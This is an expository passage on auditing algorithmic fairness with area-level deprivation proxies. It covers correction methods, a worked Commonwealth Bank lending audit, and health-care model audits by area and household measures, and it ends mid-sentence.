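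The errors also vary with whether a household has children. Among disadvantaged households, 6% of those with children lived in the most advantaged areas, compared with 14% of those without. An audit by area would therefore be more likely to overlook disadvantaged households without children.

The index's definition of advantage may differ from a lender's. The index counts mortgage repayments of $2,900 a month or more as a strong sign of advantage, with a loading of 0.79. This makes sense as a measure of living standards, since poor households can rarely get such a loan, but a credit model may treat the same repayments as a burden.

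The ABS does not release scores for individual households, so an auditor cannot look up an applicant. It does publish the percentage of households in each quarter of the index for every SA1, which is enough for some of the corrections below. Updates are uncertain because the index is not part of the bureau's regular work and depends on outside funding (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Index of Household Advantage and Disadvantage (IHAD)*, 2025).

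### Dividing by the known error

The simplest correction is to divide the gap between areas by p₁ − p₀, which reverses the attenuation rule. A 2.3-point gap then becomes 2.3 / 0.229, or 10 points.

The correction also multiplies every other error by more than four. If the lender lowers its refusal rate by 3 points in disadvantaged areas, as in the earlier example, the correction turns the area gap of −0.7 into −3.1, although the true personal gap is 9.4. If the lender raises the rate by 3 points instead, the corrected gap is 23, although the true gap is 10.6.

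The correction also fails if the census shares do not match those among the applicants. Suppose a lender sets a minimum income, and 20% of its applicants from the lowest two deciles are disadvantaged, compared with 8% of those from elsewhere. A 10-point personal gap would then produce an area gap of 1.2 points, and dividing by the census figure of 0.229 would give 5.2 points instead of 10. The problem is even clearer for a lender that operates only in Canberra, where national shares would be very inaccurate.

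The auditor can therefore safely divide by the known error only with evidence that similar people have similar outcomes in different areas, and with error rates for a population like the lender's.

### Counting people in fractions

An auditor can instead use the share of disadvantaged households in each applicant's SA1 to count the applicant partly in each group, as with postcodes earlier. Chen and colleagues propose this method for race and work out when it gives the right answer.

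The fractional method estimates the personal gap correctly if neighbours from different groups have the same average outcome. Dividing by the known error requires nearly the opposite, that people in the same group have the same average outcome in different areas. For the lender with refusal rates of 18.8% and 16.5%, the fractional method gives disadvantaged people a refusal rate of 0.348 × 18.8% + 0.652 × 16.5%, or 17.3%, and everyone else a rate of 16.8%. The estimated personal gap is therefore half a percentage point, while dividing the same area gap by the known error gives 10 percentage points.

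In lending, neighbours from different groups are unlikely to fare alike, because most credit models use applicants' own incomes or debts. If a lender refuses disadvantaged people more often than their neighbours, the fractional method underestimates the gap between individuals. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where the method understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. They knew the applicants' race and also estimated it from census tract alone. Assigning each applicant a single race generally overstated the gaps, by an amount that depended heavily on the minimum probability required to assign a race. Raising that cutoff from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants with no assigned race from 6.5% to 63%.

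The fractional estimate is still useful as a minimum if the auditor is confident that disadvantaged people do no better than their neighbours within each area. It can also be accurate if the auditor estimates each person's chance of being disadvantaged from all the model's inputs, not only their area. This works because people with identical inputs get identical predictions, whatever their group. But it requires a separate dataset that records both those inputs and whether each person is disadvantaged, which few auditors have.

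### Reporting a range

When neither assumption is credible, the auditor can report every personal gap that is consistent with the data. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study an auditor with two separate files. One gives each person's location and the decision about them, and the other gives the group make-up of each location. They prove that these files cannot determine the gap, however many records they contain, unless location perfectly predicts either the group or the decision.

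The files do set limits on how many applicants can be both disadvantaged and refused. In an area with N applicants, of whom D are disadvantaged and R are refused, that number can't exceed the smaller of D and R, and it can't be less than D + R − N or less than zero. Here are the limits for 10,000 applicants to the lender in the example.

| | Applicants | Disadvantaged | Refused | Both, at least | Both, at most |
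|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lowest deciles | 1,766 | 675 | 332 | 0 | 332 |
| Other areas | 8,234 | 1,262 | 1,361 | 0 | 1,262 |

At one extreme, the lender refused 1,594 of the 1,937 disadvantaged applicants (82%) and 99 of the 8,063 others (1%), a gap of 81 points. At the other, it refused no disadvantaged applicants and 21% of the others, a gap of −21 points. The range from −21 to 81 points is valid, but so wide that a regulator can learn almost nothing from it.

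Smaller areas can narrow the range of possible disparities, particularly if nearly all of their residents belong to one group. In Aurukun, a remote community in Queensland, 93% of households are in the most disadvantaged quarter, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Index of Household Advantage and Disadvantage* (2025). If applicants there resemble the residents, the area's overall refusal rate will be close to the rate for its disadvantaged applicants. Few areas are so uniform. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for race in mortgage data when they used location or income as the proxy. They found narrow ranges only in a study of drug doses, where genetic data predicted race very well.

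The auditor can also add assumptions and show how the answer depends on them. Combining the two formulas for d and e gives, for this lender,

personal gap = 0.5 + 0.95 × d

so the personal gap depends almost entirely on the difference between neighbours, which the area data do not reveal. If the auditor believes that the lender refuses disadvantaged people between 0 and 20 points more often than their neighbours, the range is 0.5 to 19.5 points. This is much narrower than −21 to 81, but the auditor's belief does most of the work, and the report should say where it came from.

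*Beyond Internal Data* takes a similar approach with several incomplete datasets, calculating the range of a fairness measure across every combined dataset that would match them all. In its tests on simulated and real data, the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. Such ranges can still miss the true gap if the datasets describe different people, for example if the census shares for residents are wrong for a lender's applicants.

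### Asking a sample of people

The most reliable remedy is to ask some applicants about their personal circumstances. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants answer a few questions about their households, about 194 will belong to the most disadvantaged fifth. If the lender rejects 25% of that group and 15% of the others, the auditor would estimate a gap of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points at 95% confidence.

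That is still more precise than the area audit would be with ten times as many people. With 10,000 applicants, the 2.3-point gap between areas has a margin of error of about 2 points. Correcting the gap for the known error enlarges the margin in the same proportion, so the corrected estimate is 10 points, give or take 8.7. It is also right only if the area itself has no effect, which the sample doesn't need to assume.

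The auditor can also use a sample to check the assumptions behind the other methods. They can estimate d by comparing disadvantaged people with others in the same kind of area, and e by comparing similar people in different areas. They can then apply the formulas to older records, for which it is too late to survey the applicants, as long as the lender's model and customers have not changed much.

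Some organisations will not need a survey. *Socioeconomic status and the allocation of government resources in Australia* (Lim, Gemici and colleagues, 2011) recommends replacing area measures with the administrative records that governments increasingly hold about individuals. A benefits office, for instance, may already have records of household incomes.

The amount of personal data an audit needs depends partly on its purpose. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels in US census data to test whether this would change which method an audit recommends for making a model fairer. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8%, when the audit was rerun with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people.

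This is encouraging for an auditor who has labels for only some people and wants to choose between fixes. It offers little evidence about measuring the gap itself, because Tomar hid labels only from the methods and used the complete set to evaluate them. With no labels at all, methods that rely on group membership produced the same model as no correction.

A sample can give misleading results if the people who answer differ from those who do not. If refused applicants are half as likely to respond as approved ones, the measured refusal rates fall from 25% and 15% to about 14% and 8%, and the 10-point gap becomes 6. The lender knows whom it refused, so the auditor can correct this by counting each refused respondent twice. That does not work if disadvantaged people who were refused are especially reluctant to answer, since the auditor does not know how many of them there are. Asking the questions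 before the decision prevents a refusal from affecting who responds, but some people will still decline to answer. Applicants also need to know that their answers will not affect the loan.

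## A lending audit worked through

At a machine-learning conference in 2021, Coston and colleagues presented a study of a hypothetical lender that wanted to narrow the differences in access to credit between parts of Australia. The lender would replace its credit-scoring model with one that was about as accurate but whose predictions differed less between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. The study compared applicants by region, although a lender usually knows its applicants' incomes and can compare poorer applicants with richer ones directly.

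### The loans and the regions

The study used 7,414 personal loan applications, a 2% sample of more than 360,000 submitted to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. People use these loans to buy a used car, refinance debts or pay for a wedding or funeral. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022), a follow-up with the same bank's data, reports a median loan of A$10,000 and a median offered interest rate of 14.9% a year.

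To group the applicants, Coston and colleagues gave each SA4 the population-weighted average of its SA2s' IRSD scores. They classed the most disadvantaged quarter of SA4s as disadvantaged, or about 22 of the 89 mapped under Australia's 2016 boundaries.

These regions accounted for 21.7% of the applications but only 19.7% of the funded loans. A loan counts as funded if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms, which happened for 44.9% of applications. These percentages are enough to work out the funding rate in each group.

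| | Disadvantaged regions | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 1,609 | about 5,805 |
| Funded | about 656 | about 2,673 |
| Share funded | 40.8% | 46.0% |

The gap is about 5 percentage points. Some of the unfunded applicants turned down an offer from the bank, so this is not a gap in the bank's refusal rates.

### Defaults that nobody observed

About 67 of the funded loans (2.0%) defaulted within five months. For the other roughly 4,085 applications, nobody knows whether the applicant would have defaulted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and here past decisions by the bank and its customers determined which applications have one.

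A lender could ignore the problem and train its model only on funded loans, an approach credit analysts call "known good-bad". But the model must score everyone who applies, including kinds of people the bank has rarely lent to, so its accuracy among past borrowers may be a poor guide to its accuracy among all applicants.

Coston and colleagues instead predicted the missing outcomes. Their method assumes that

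P(default | X, funded) = P(default | X, not funded)

where X is the information recorded about the applicant, and "default" for an unfunded applicant means that the person would have defaulted if given the loan. In other words, two applicants with identical records are equally likely to default, whether or not they got the money. The method also needs every kind of applicant to have some chance of being funded, or there would be no similar loans to learn from.

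Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. The lender funds 40 of them and 2 default, a rate of 5%. The method assigns each of the 60 unfunded applicants a 5% chance of default, or 3 expected defaults in total. The study tested two versions of this method. The first keeps the real outcomes of the 40 funded loans and uses the 5% prediction only for the 60 unfunded applicants. The second uses the prediction for all 100, which removes some of the luck in who defaulted. The lender then trains its credit model on all 100 applicants.

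The assumption can fail in either direction. If loan officers refuse people because of worrying phone calls that are not in the data, unfunded applicants will be riskier than their records suggest. They will be safer than their records suggest if people with good prospects turn the bank down for a competitor's lower rate.

### Searching among models of similar accuracy

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. It happens when several inputs carry much the same information about default. If one of those inputs also differs sharply between regions, a model that relies on the others may be nearly as accurate and have a smaller regional gap.

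Coston and colleagues searched for the model with the smallest gap in average predictions between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else, while keeping the model's average loss at or below a limit. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes, and the limit is based on the loss of a benchmark model. The invented example below sets the limit 1% above the benchmark's loss.

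| Model | Average loss | Average prediction, disadvantaged regions | Average prediction, other regions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.0500 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| Second | 0.0503 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 1.2 points |
| Third | 0.0520 | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.3 points |

The limit is 0.0505, so the search rejects the third model and picks the second. A real search can't list every model, so the study's algorithm trains a model repeatedly, putting more weight on accuracy when the loss is above the limit and more on the gap when the loss is below it.

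The same method can be used to find the largest gap as well as the smallest, which gives an auditor the range of gaps among models of similar accuracy. If the lender's model is near the top of that range, the lender could narrow its regional gap with little loss of accuracy. If even the smallest gap is large, the lender would have to accept a less accurate model or consider a different kind of model to reduce it.

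The search covered only linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Coston and colleagues trained their own linear models as benchmarks. They did not test Commonwealth Bank's credit score, so their results do not show how that score treated any region.

### A test with artificial outcomes

Nobody can check a prediction about a loan that was never made, so the study used a semi-synthetic test, which combines real applications with artificial outcomes. Coston and colleagues used the bank's records to estimate each applicant's chances of being funded and of defaulting. They then used those chances to randomly assign each applicant an artificial funding decision and outcome. An applicant with an estimated 3% chance of default, for example, had a 3% chance of being assigned a default.

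They trained their models as if they could see the outcomes of only the artificially funded loans. They then tested the models on applications they had set aside, for which they knew every artificial outcome.

The searches that filled in the missing outcomes reduced the gap between regions and stayed about as accurate as the benchmarks. They were more accurate than the models trained only on funded loans, and only one of those models had a smaller gap. The accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

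This is good evidence that the method works when its main assumption is true. It can't show whether the assumption is true at Commonwealth Bank, because the artificial funding decisions and outcomes both depended only on recorded information. A real loan officer may also act on information that was never recorded, such as a worrying phone call. The artificial defaults also came from a model fitted to at most 67 or so real ones, which is very few for learning who defaults. The study graphs the gaps without stating their sizes, so readers can cite the direction of the result but not an exact reduction.

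### What funded loans hide

Coston and colleagues also tested the same models on funded applicants alone. This made the regional gap look smaller and the accuracy look better than they were among all applicants, both for the models trained only on funded loans and for a method that reweights those loans to resemble all applications.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gives safe applicants a 2% chance of default and risky ones 10%. The bank funds 80% of the safe applicants and 20% of the risky ones, wherever they live.

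| | Disadvantaged regions | Other regions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 safe, 50 risky | 75 safe, 25 risky | |
| Average prediction | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| Funded applicants | 40 safe, 10 risky | 60 safe, 5 risky | |
| Average prediction | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 point |

The bank has already screened out most of the risky applicants, who are more common in the disadvantaged regions. Borrowers in the two groups are therefore more alike than applicants were, and an auditor who looks only at borrowers finds half the gap that exists among all applicants.

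The auditor can easily avoid this mistake by calculating average predictions across all applications in the files, funded or not. But many lenders keep better records of their borrowers than of the applicants they rejected, so an auditor should ask for both sets of records before starting.

### The choice of regions

The study averaged twice, because the SA2 scores were already averages of SA1 scores. That does little harm if the weights are right, as the section on combining areas explained. The size of the regions matters much more. There are about 57,500 SA1s, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Population by Age and Sex, Regions of Australia, 2016*, so an average SA4 contains about 650 of them. Many applicants from the disadvantaged quarter of SA4s will live in comfortable suburbs, and many people in very poor suburbs will count as advantaged because the rest of their region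 is better off.

Coston and colleagues describe the most disadvantaged 5% of SA4s as largely outback. That is only four or five regions, and outback regions are thinly populated, so few of the 1,609 applications may come from them. The remaining 17 or 18 regions probably include country towns and the outskirts of cities. An applicant in a remote mining town and one in an outer suburb have little in common except a low regional average. A single gap calculated for the whole group can't show whether the model treats them alike.

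The Australian Bureau of Statistics designed SA4s to represent labour markets. A gap between SA4s may therefore partly reflect where jobs were scarce in 2017 to 2019, and losing a job is a real reason for missing loan payments. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) warns that, in audits of places in general, outcomes can cluster for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets, and the clusters can line up with a protected group's neighbourhoods by chance. With only 22 regions in one group and 67 in the other, a downturn in two or three regions could move the result noticeably.

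The study therefore supports the finding that models trained on these applications predicted different average risks for applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants, and that a different choice of model could narrow that gap. This suits the lender Coston and colleagues imagined, which had a regional goal. The finding doesn't extend to poor and rich applicants, because the gap between them may be much larger than the regional gap, or the regional gap may come from the regions themselves. It also doesn't extend to racial groups. Outback regions have relatively many Indigenous residents, but most people in the disadvantaged quarter are not Indigenous, and many Indigenous Australians live elsewhere.

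### What finer geography would test

A repeat of the audit could use the same applications and models but attach an SA1 score to each address. The sample has only about one application for every eight SA1s, but the auditor would pool applicants from all low-scoring SA1s across the country. The full file would provide about six applications per SA1.

The new gap would help show whether the model responds to conditions across a whole region or to disadvantage in particular neighbourhoods. Suppose 20% of applicants live in disadvantaged SA4s. In those regions, 60% of applicants live in low-scoring SA1s, compared with 10% elsewhere. Two hypothetical models have the following average predictions.

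| | Model R | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged SA4, low-scoring SA1 | 5% | 6% |
| Disadvantaged SA4, other SA1 | 5% | 4% |
| Other SA4, low-scoring SA1 | 4% | 6% |
| Other SA4, other SA1 | 4% | 4% |
| Gap between SA4 groups | 1 point | 1 point |
| Gap between SA1 groups | 0.5 points | 2 points |

An auditor using the original design can't distinguish model R, which responds only to the region, from model N, which responds only to the neighbourhood. With SA1 groups, the gap halves for model R and doubles for model N. Comparing low-scoring SA1s with others in the same SA4 would make the difference even clearer, because both groups would share a labour market.

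Repeating the audit with SA1s would not avoid the modifiable areal unit problem, because SA1s have boundaries too. *B-Fair* (2026) identifies this problem as a weakness of all zone-based fairness scores. A result that held for SA1s, SA2s and SA4s would be more convincing than a result from any one of them.

The bank also recorded applicants' incomes, so a repeat of the audit could check whether closing the regional gap helps poorer applicants, which it might not. Suppose there are 100 applicants from disadvantaged regions, 50 of them poor, and 100 from elsewhere, 25 of them poor.

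| Average prediction | Benchmark | Model with the smallest regional gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, disadvantaged region | 8% | 8% |
| Not poor, disadvantaged region | 4% | 2% |
| Poor, other region | 8% | 8% |
| Not poor, other region | 4% | 4% |
| Gap between regions | 1 point | 0 |
| Gap between poor applicants and the rest | 4 points | 4.8 points |

The second model closes the regional gap by predicting lower risk for better-off applicants in disadvantaged regions, perhaps by giving more weight to home ownership, which is easier to achieve where houses are cheap. Poor applicants gain nothing, and the gap between them and everyone else grows. A lender that chooses a model by its regional gap should therefore also check the gap by personal income before and after the change, if it has data on applicants' incomes.

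### Later work on the same bank

Rambachan and colleagues used Commonwealth Bank data again, analyzing 372,346 applications from the same two years as the earlier study. This time they grouped applicants by personal income instead of region, and they no longer assumed that funded and unfunded applicants with identical records are equally risky.

About a third of these applications were funded, compared with 44.9% in the earlier sample. That difference is far too large to be due to chance in a random sample of 7,414, so the two files probably differ in which applications they include or how they count them. This mismatch is another reason not to treat the 5-point funding gap as a precise figure for the bank.

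Rambachan and colleagues replaced the old assumption by letting unfunded applicants be up to some multiple as risky as funded ones with the same records, and calculated the range of possible results. The assumption mattered for individuals, since a cautious score that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as risky would have changed the decision on 10.1% of all applications if the bank funded only the safest third. Their range excludes the possibility that unfunded applicants are safer because they found a better loan elsewhere.

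They then compared the errors of a credit score, which they had also built themselves, for applicants above and below the median income. Among funded loans, the error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group. This difference could disappear only if the analysis allowed unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same records.

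The difference between these figures may mostly reflect how often each group defaults, rather than the score being less reliable for poorer people. The paper calls the figures mean square errors, but they look like the square roots of mean square errors, since predicting 2% for everyone would give a mean square error of about 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14. In that case, a score that couldn't tell borrowers apart would produce about the same two figures if 2.9% of lower-income borrowers and 1.9% of the others defaulted. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the default rate in this way, was almost the same for both groups, at 0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it.

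These results are about errors, whereas the 2021 study measured average predictions, so comparing them can't show whether the regional gap was larger or smaller than the income gap. The bank's data could be used to compare the two gaps, which would be a useful test of how well regions stand in for people.

### Later work on the search

Other researchers have taken up the model search more than the regional grouping, largely because American disparate-impact cases can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Searching among models of similar accuracy is a direct way to look for one. A lender that doesn't search may use a needlessly discriminatory model, since *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work showing that a model picked at random from the accurate ones can discriminate much more than the least discriminatory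 of them.

The result depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose, and the law is vague about this. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes several rules that financial institutions use. Some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model on a measure such as accuracy. Others accept an alternative if its performance falls within the current model's margin of error, or if it still beats an older version of the system. The first rule would work badly for the Commonwealth Bank loans if accuracy meant the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. Only 2% of funded loans defaulted, so a model that always predicts no default would be 98% accurate and would pass.

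The study's restriction to linear models is also open to question. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as different versions of one type, and uses mortgage lending as its example. Such a comparison could find a model with a smaller gap than any linear model, though a lender may prefer a linear model because it is easier to explain to a customer who has been refused.

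Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, class the 2021 study with work that treats the search as an optimisation or auditing exercise, without accounting for how much the result would vary from sample to sample. With about 67 defaults, it could vary a lot, and a model that looks fair and accurate in one sample may be neither in the next. Their method tests whether a less discriminatory alternative exists in the wider population. If funded and unfunded applicants with identical records are equally risky, it also gives a margin of error for the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

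They also have a result that does not need that assumption, for models that make yes-or-no decisions and audits that measure fairness by the gap in approval rates. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make the current model one of the best available, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could use this result without arguing about who would have repaid.

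The method applies only when the model's inputs do not fully determine a person's group. This condition fails if a lender's model uses the applicant's postcode or region and the auditor defines the groups by region. Liu and colleagues are still developing software and have not yet applied the method to real loans.

Outside investigators rarely have the lender's data. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that they also still lack efficient ways to find equally accurate, less biased models. Access to the data can make an area-based index unnecessary. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used individual loans from a large American online lender to study race and gender directly, testing whether the lender earned different profits from different groups. It found that the lender's risk model was miscalibrated,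 meaning its predictions did not match actual outcomes for some groups. Adding race and gender to the model could correct this, but would break US fair-lending law.

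## What health-care audits find with area and household measures

In the United States, an auditor can use a patient's address to find public records about the home and an index score for the neighbourhood, and can then group the same patients by either measure. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, did this with models that predict dementia. Poorer patients mostly got worse predictions by either measure, but the size of the gap varied a great deal between measures, and some of the largest gaps were based on about ten cases of dementia.

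### The same dementia models, grouped by area and by house

All the patients lived in Olmsted County, Minnesota. The smaller cohort came from a long-running study that examines randomly invited residents, and had 3,041 people, 679 of whom developed dementia. The larger came from the county's linked medical records and had 19,572 people, 7,335 of whom had a diagnosis code for dementia. Four common types of model used age, sex and five years of diagnosis codes to predict whether a patient would develop dementia in the following year. The researchers trained each model on 70% of a cohort and tested it on the rest.

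They classed patients as poor in three ways: by a national ADI rank of 76 to 100, by a state ADI rank of 8 to 10, and by a score in the lowest quarter of the Housing-Based Socioeconomic Status index (HOUSES). Only the smaller cohort had HOUSES scores.

HOUSES scores a person's own home by standardising and adding up its value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms, all taken from county property-tax records. A higher score means a better-off household. Researchers can calculate the index without a questionnaire, even for an old address. It is still a proxy, since a widow on a small pension may live in a large house. Because the published ADI depends mostly on local home values, comparing it with HOUSES is partly a comparison between the value of a patient's house and the value of the houses around it.

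Of the 652 people whom HOUSES classed as poor, only 12% were also poor by the national ADI and 40% by the state ADI. Liu, Garg and colleagues conclude that the measures pick out different people. The 12% figure overstates the difference, because the national ADI classed only 129 people as poor, so the overlap could not have been above 20%. Of those people, 78 (60%) were also poor by HOUSES, nearly three times the share expected by chance. The state ADI classed 774 people as poor, and only 34% of them were poor by HOUSES, compared with 21% of the whole cohort.

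The study's error rate is the average of the share of dementia cases a model missed and the share of healthy people it wrongly flagged. Random guessing would give 50%. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was for poor patients than for the rest.

| Model | Smaller cohort, national ADI | Smaller cohort, state ADI | Smaller cohort, HOUSES | Larger cohort, national ADI | Larger cohort, state ADI |
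|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Logistic regression | 12.2 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 14.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |

In the smaller cohort, all three measures show a gap in the same direction, but they differ on which model is worst. Random forest has the largest gap by state ADI and one of the smallest by HOUSES. The support vector machine was nearly useless for everyone, with an error rate of about 46% even for better-off patients, though it looks fair by most measures.

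The national ADI figures for the smaller cohort are not very reliable. Only 35 of the 129 poor patients had dementia, so the test set would have contained about ten of those 35, and missing one more would raise the error rate by about 5 points. The paper marks nearly every difference as statistically significant, even though most of the confidence intervals overlap widely. For example, the support vector machine's error rates for men by national ADI were 44.2% and 45.3%, and the confidence interval for the second ran from 12% to 67%. Most likely, the significance tests treated 1,000 resampled error rates per group as 1,000 separate observations, which would make almost any difference look significant.

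In the larger cohort, seven of the eight gaps were between 1 and 3 points. This suggests that chance produced much of the variation in the smaller cohort, although the two also differed in how doctors identified dementia. The larger cohort relied on diagnosis codes, and poorer people with dementia may never get a diagnosis. For these people, the audit counts a correct flag as a false alarm and a missed case as a success.

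Combining men and women hid a further difference. When HOUSES was used to identify poor patients, the random forest's error rate was 10.8 points higher for poor men than for other men, but 5.2 points lower for poor women than for other women. The intervals overlap here too, so this difference needs to be checked in a larger sample.

Liu, Garg and colleagues also tried to shrink the gaps by adding artificial records of poor patients to the training data. When they chose the poor patients by HOUSES, the random forest model's gap by HOUSES fell from 8% to 2% of the better-off group's error rate, but its gap by national ADI rose from 8% to 25%, according to the paper's table (the text gives 30%). Their results give little support to their suggestion that HOUSES may work better than area measures for reducing bias, since choosing patients by state ADI reduced the HOUSES gap about as well in three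 of the four models.

The paper also converts the naive Bayes model's gap by HOUSES into 69 more misclassified poor patients per 1,000. That figure would be right if half the people screened had dementia, because the error measure weights missed cases and false alarms equally. In ordinary screening few people have dementia, so the figure would depend almost entirely on false alarms.

An earlier HOUSES audit, from 2021, had similar strengths and weaknesses. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested two models that predicted asthma attacks in children. The combined rate of missed attacks and false alarms was 35% higher for poor children in one model and 25% higher in the other. Most of the difference came from missed attacks, which the second model made at twice the rate for poor children as for others. This may be partly because poor children's records more often lacked information such as the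 severity of their asthma. But the test set had at most 290 children, about a fifth of them poor, so the missed-attack rate for poor children was probably based on about 20 who had attacks.

### Proxies whose errors differ by race

A household measure can also misclassify people, and may do so more often in one racial group than another. Makkad, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status*, tested an area index and a household measure on 1,257,391 children born in Ohio from 2012 to 2021. The area index combined census-tract measures such as poverty, public assistance and vacant housing. The household measure was whether the family lacked private health insurance. Their benchmark for low socioeconomic position was a birth parent who had not finished high school.

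| Share of children whom the proxy classed as disadvantaged | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Area index, parent did not finish high school | 81% | 54% |
| Area index, parent finished high school | 60% | 19% |
| Insurance, parent did not finish high school | 94% | 90% |
| Insurance, parent finished high school | 73% | 33% |

Both proxies correctly identified more of the disadvantaged Black children, but also wrongly classed far more Black children as disadvantaged. Black children whose parents had studied beyond high school lived in areas with the same median deprivation as white children whose parents had not finished high school.

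Such errors can hide one disparity and create the appearance of another. In an invented example, 15% of sick children of each race have a parent who did not finish high school. A hospital's model misses 40% of these children and 10% of the others, whatever their race or address, so the true gap by parental education is 30 points for both races. With the Ohio error rates, an audit by area would find that the model misses 16% of Black children in deprived areas and 12% elsewhere, a gap of only 4 points. For white children the figures would be 20% and 13%, a gap of only 7 points. Within deprived areas, the audit would also show the model missing white children more often than Black children, although its miss rates are the same for both races when parents have the same education.

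The benchmark, however, is narrow. A parent who finished high school may still earn very little, and families usually need a low income to qualify for Medicaid, which covered most of the children without private insurance. Many of the "errors" in the insurance measure are therefore probably poor children whom the benchmark missed. If Black parents earn less than white parents with the same schooling, some of the racial difference in the table reflects income, which is why an auditor should choose the benchmark as carefully as the proxy.

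### Audits by deprivation band

Most clinical audits have no household measure and compare patients by area alone. In Britain they often use the Townsend score, an area index based on unemployment, overcrowding, car ownership and home ownership. In *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts heart disease and stroke on 144,370 London general practice records held out from training, and compared the results across Townsend fifths. The overall AUC was 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women. It tended to fall as deprivation rose, though for men it recovered somewhat in the most deprived fifth.

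The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation in AUC between the fifths is more than chance would produce, was 83% for both sexes. The variation could still be small, because in a sample this large even small differences stand out from chance. Many patients also contributed several records, and the calculation overstated the certainty if it treated these as independent. An auditor should report the AUC for each fifth as well as I².

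Small studies have the opposite problem. *Development of a Multilevel Model to Identify Patients at Risk for Delay* (Frosch, Hasler and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built to predict which cancer patients would wait more than 60 days for treatment. The model's AUC was 0.713 for all patients and 0.665 for those from the most disadvantaged fifth of neighbourhoods. But the 95% interval for the disadvantaged group ran from 0.563 to 0.757, so the model may have been little better than guessing for these patients, or better than it was for patients overall. The study had 6,409 patients, but only 794 lived in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and only 20% of patients were in the test set. The estimate therefore rests on about 160 people, 40 of whom had a delay.

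Scotland's health service calculates a monthly score for about 80% of the population that estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors use the score to decide whom to help early. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues compared 923,000 people in the most deprived fifth of areas with 803,000 in the least deprived fifth. The score was well calibrated in both groups. For example, about 30% of people with a score of 30% had an emergency admission or died. Even so, false alarms made up a larger share of the people flagged in the least deprived fifth than in the most deprived fifth.

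A score can be accurate in both groups and still produce this difference. In an invented example, a doctor flags everyone with a score of at least 40%.

| | Most deprived | Least deprived |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Average score of those flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Flagged but not admitted | 40 | 20 |
| Not admitted in total | 880 | 960 |
| False alarms as a share of people flagged | 40% | 50% |
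| False alarms as a share of people not admitted | 4.5% | 2.1% |

The flagged people in the deprived group have higher scores, so a smaller share of the flags are mistaken. But the doctor flags many more people in that group, so a larger share of those who stay out of hospital are flagged by mistake. Thoma and colleagues used the first calculation and the dementia study used the second. Both papers call their result a false-positive measure, so an auditor comparing their findings needs to check the denominators.

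Thoma and colleagues also looked at people who had an emergency admission, or died, despite a score below 10%. External causes such as accidents, assaults and self-harm were especially common among these cases in the most deprived fifth. Such events are hard to predict from medical records, so retraining the model might not help much. The researchers argue against changing the score to equalise error rates, because this would make it less accurate overall.

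### When a less accurate model still helps

An accuracy score shows how well a model sorts patients, but not how much good the sorting does. A measure called net benefit comes closer. It counts the sick people a model finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

TP is the number of sick people the model flags, FP is the number of healthy people it flags, N is the number of patients, and t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 20%, they accept up to four false alarms for each sick person found, so each false alarm subtracts 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter of a point.

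Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that this formula is unsuitable for comparing groups. If doctors treat nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the decision hurts a group with more illness far more. Their version includes the illness that was there to begin with:

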